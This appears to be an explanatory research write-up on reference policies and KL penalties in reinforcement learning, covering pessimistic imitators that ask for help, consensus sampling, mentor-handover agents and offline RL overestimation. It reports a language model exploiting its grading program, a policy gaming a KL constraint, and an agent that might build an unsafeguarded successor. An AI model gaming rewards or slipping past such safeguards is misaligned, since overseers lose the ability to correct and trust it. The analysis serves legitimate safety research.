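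They also couldn't measure how far the teacher had moved from real conversations. A policy restricted to one in 22,000 of the reference's conversations has a divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data shows a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they infer that the teacher was further from the data than from the model. That is plausible, but web text may contain more blank or broken transcripts than they suppose.

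### Total variation fails even with a perfect reference

Replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation budget, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

For the demonstrator with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a budget of 0.1 gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so all the added probability goes to the action with the highest reward. Suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of 5 to a fourth action that the demonstrator never takes. The policy then takes it 10% of the time. A KL penalty towards the demonstrator would keep that action's probability at zero, but a KL penalty towards an imitator that gives it any probability would not. A cap on probability ratios, as in a quantilizer, would limit the increase but still allow the action.

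### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action:

1. Rank the possible demonstrators by their current weight.
2. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
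3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the real demonstrator to act.

Suppose three plausible models of a driver assign braking, steering and accelerating the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, never accelerates and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the models equally would accelerate about 3% of the time.

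The proof that this reference is at least as strict as the trusted policy takes one line. If the true demonstrator is among the remaining models, the pessimistic probability π_p(a) can't exceed π_E(a) for any action. So log(π(a)/π_p(a)) is at least log(π(a)/π_E(a)), and averaging over π gives

KL(π‖π_p) ≥ KL(π‖π_E).

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. If the second driver model is the true one, a policy that always brakes has a divergence of 0.69 nats from the pessimistic imitator and 0.51 from the driver. An action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero under the imitator, so every policy with a finite penalty avoids it. (For actions that the demonstrator takes rarely, the policy still has all the freedom that a KL budget allows.)

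The proof requires the true demonstrator to be on the original list of models. If α is below δ times the demonstrator's starting weight, the demonstrator stays among the remaining models with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models, which disagree more often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite expected sum. The probability of a request at step t could still be 1/√t, for example, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the requests would never stop. The bound on the sum is also about 5 × 10^19 with two actions, a true demonstrator that starts with a weight of 0.001, and α = 0.00001.

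In a more encouraging simulation, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible demonstrators, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of all recommendations, and no client left.

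Nobody knows how to run this kind of imitator at the scale of a language model. Several trained networks could replace the list of demonstrators, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. An agent may also have no permitted action, and must then stop or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that a superhuman planner could achieve.

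Even an ordinary reference can severely limit performance. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a regulariser learned to exploit its grading program, at a rate of 49.8% with one type of prompt. A heavier KL penalty towards the initial model suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. Closeness to an imitator can therefore stop a newly discovered exploit, but it can also prevent most of the benefit of training.

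### Replies and related methods

In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader doubted that imitation is more limited than reward in new situations. They argued that if past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past behaviour should be a good guide to normal behaviour. Another commenter argued that reward generalises further, because a person might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would take. The first objection doesn't refute the theorem, which applies even when the imitator gives nearly all its probability to normal behaviour. The second commenter identified a real drawback, since a strict reference policy also rules out unusual ways of reaching good ends.

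One commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in summary. A summary would probably expose a teacher who never speaks, but the commenter said the idea needs testing.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty. Several training recipes have since dropped it, and a better reference policy makes no difference to a model trained without the penalty.

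*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical method related to the pessimistic imitator. The method combines several existing models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives to that response. It then accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer. For any set of unsafe responses, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models.

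One test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would leak a number a third of the time, but consensus sampling leaked none over 30 prompts. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and answered all of them with R = 4. The test was easy because the ordinary sources were copies of the same model, so they agreed. Separately trained language models may give the same long response very different probabilities, in which case the method would rarely answer. Consensus sampling also doesn't train a policy for reward, and if every model gives some probability to the same harmful behaviour, using the lower of their probabilities won't remove it.

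The reward-seeking agent can also be pessimistic. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) argued informally that such an agent should outperform its human mentor, and therefore an imitator of that mentor. People are far from optimal, so an agent can lose some reward by being cautious and still outperform them.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a simpler version. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows rewards as low as −L. Every theory of the world has a twin in which some new event E brings a reward of −L forever, and past experience can't rule out the twin. If E is simple, these twins have enough weight to make the agent's expected future reward very low just after E. Whenever this expectation falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent is cautious because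 of the same open-mindedness that weakened the Bayesian reference.

The agent never causes a given event E before a mentor has done so, provided L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C, so each extra bit of complexity in E doubles the L required. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor, while mentors act a shrinking share of the time. But the agent can't be computed exactly, it avoids harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, and it might build a successor without the same safeguard.

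In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace the list of all programs with an assumption that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Their agent asks a mentor for help in states unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. However, the bound on the average shortfall can shrink very slowly if states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving it takes about 4 million times as many steps.

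### When the reference is the policy that collected the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded experience. The natural reference is the policy that collected the data, which may be a mixture of people and old controllers that no one trusts much. Staying close to it keeps the learner among actions whose values it can estimate.

Actions missing from the data can look better than they are, because their value estimates are guesses and the ordinary Bellman equations use the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and each state offers ten untried actions whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average. If each update adds new errors of this size and γ = 0.9, the overestimate builds up to about 14. An offline learner can't correct the mistake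 by trying the action, as an online learner would.

Taricco notes that an entropy bonus can make this worse by giving probability to actions outside the data. A KL penalty towards the policy that collected the data rules out any action that policy never takes, but designers often have to estimate the policy by cloning, which brings back the gap between imitator and demonstrator. If the clone gives an untried action a probability of 0.001 and the learner overestimates its value by 14, the optimal policy takes that action 99.9% of the time with β = 1 and 0.4% of the time with β = 10.

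More data helps more here than in the setting of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. If the same situations recur, further recordings improve the value estimates and help the clone learn which actions to rule out. The theorem concerns situations that have never occurred, and a reward that may be wrong even if the learner estimates it perfectly.

Designers can also lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions directly, as Dai and colleagues did for unsupported tokens. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the whole reward model. Language models trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic.
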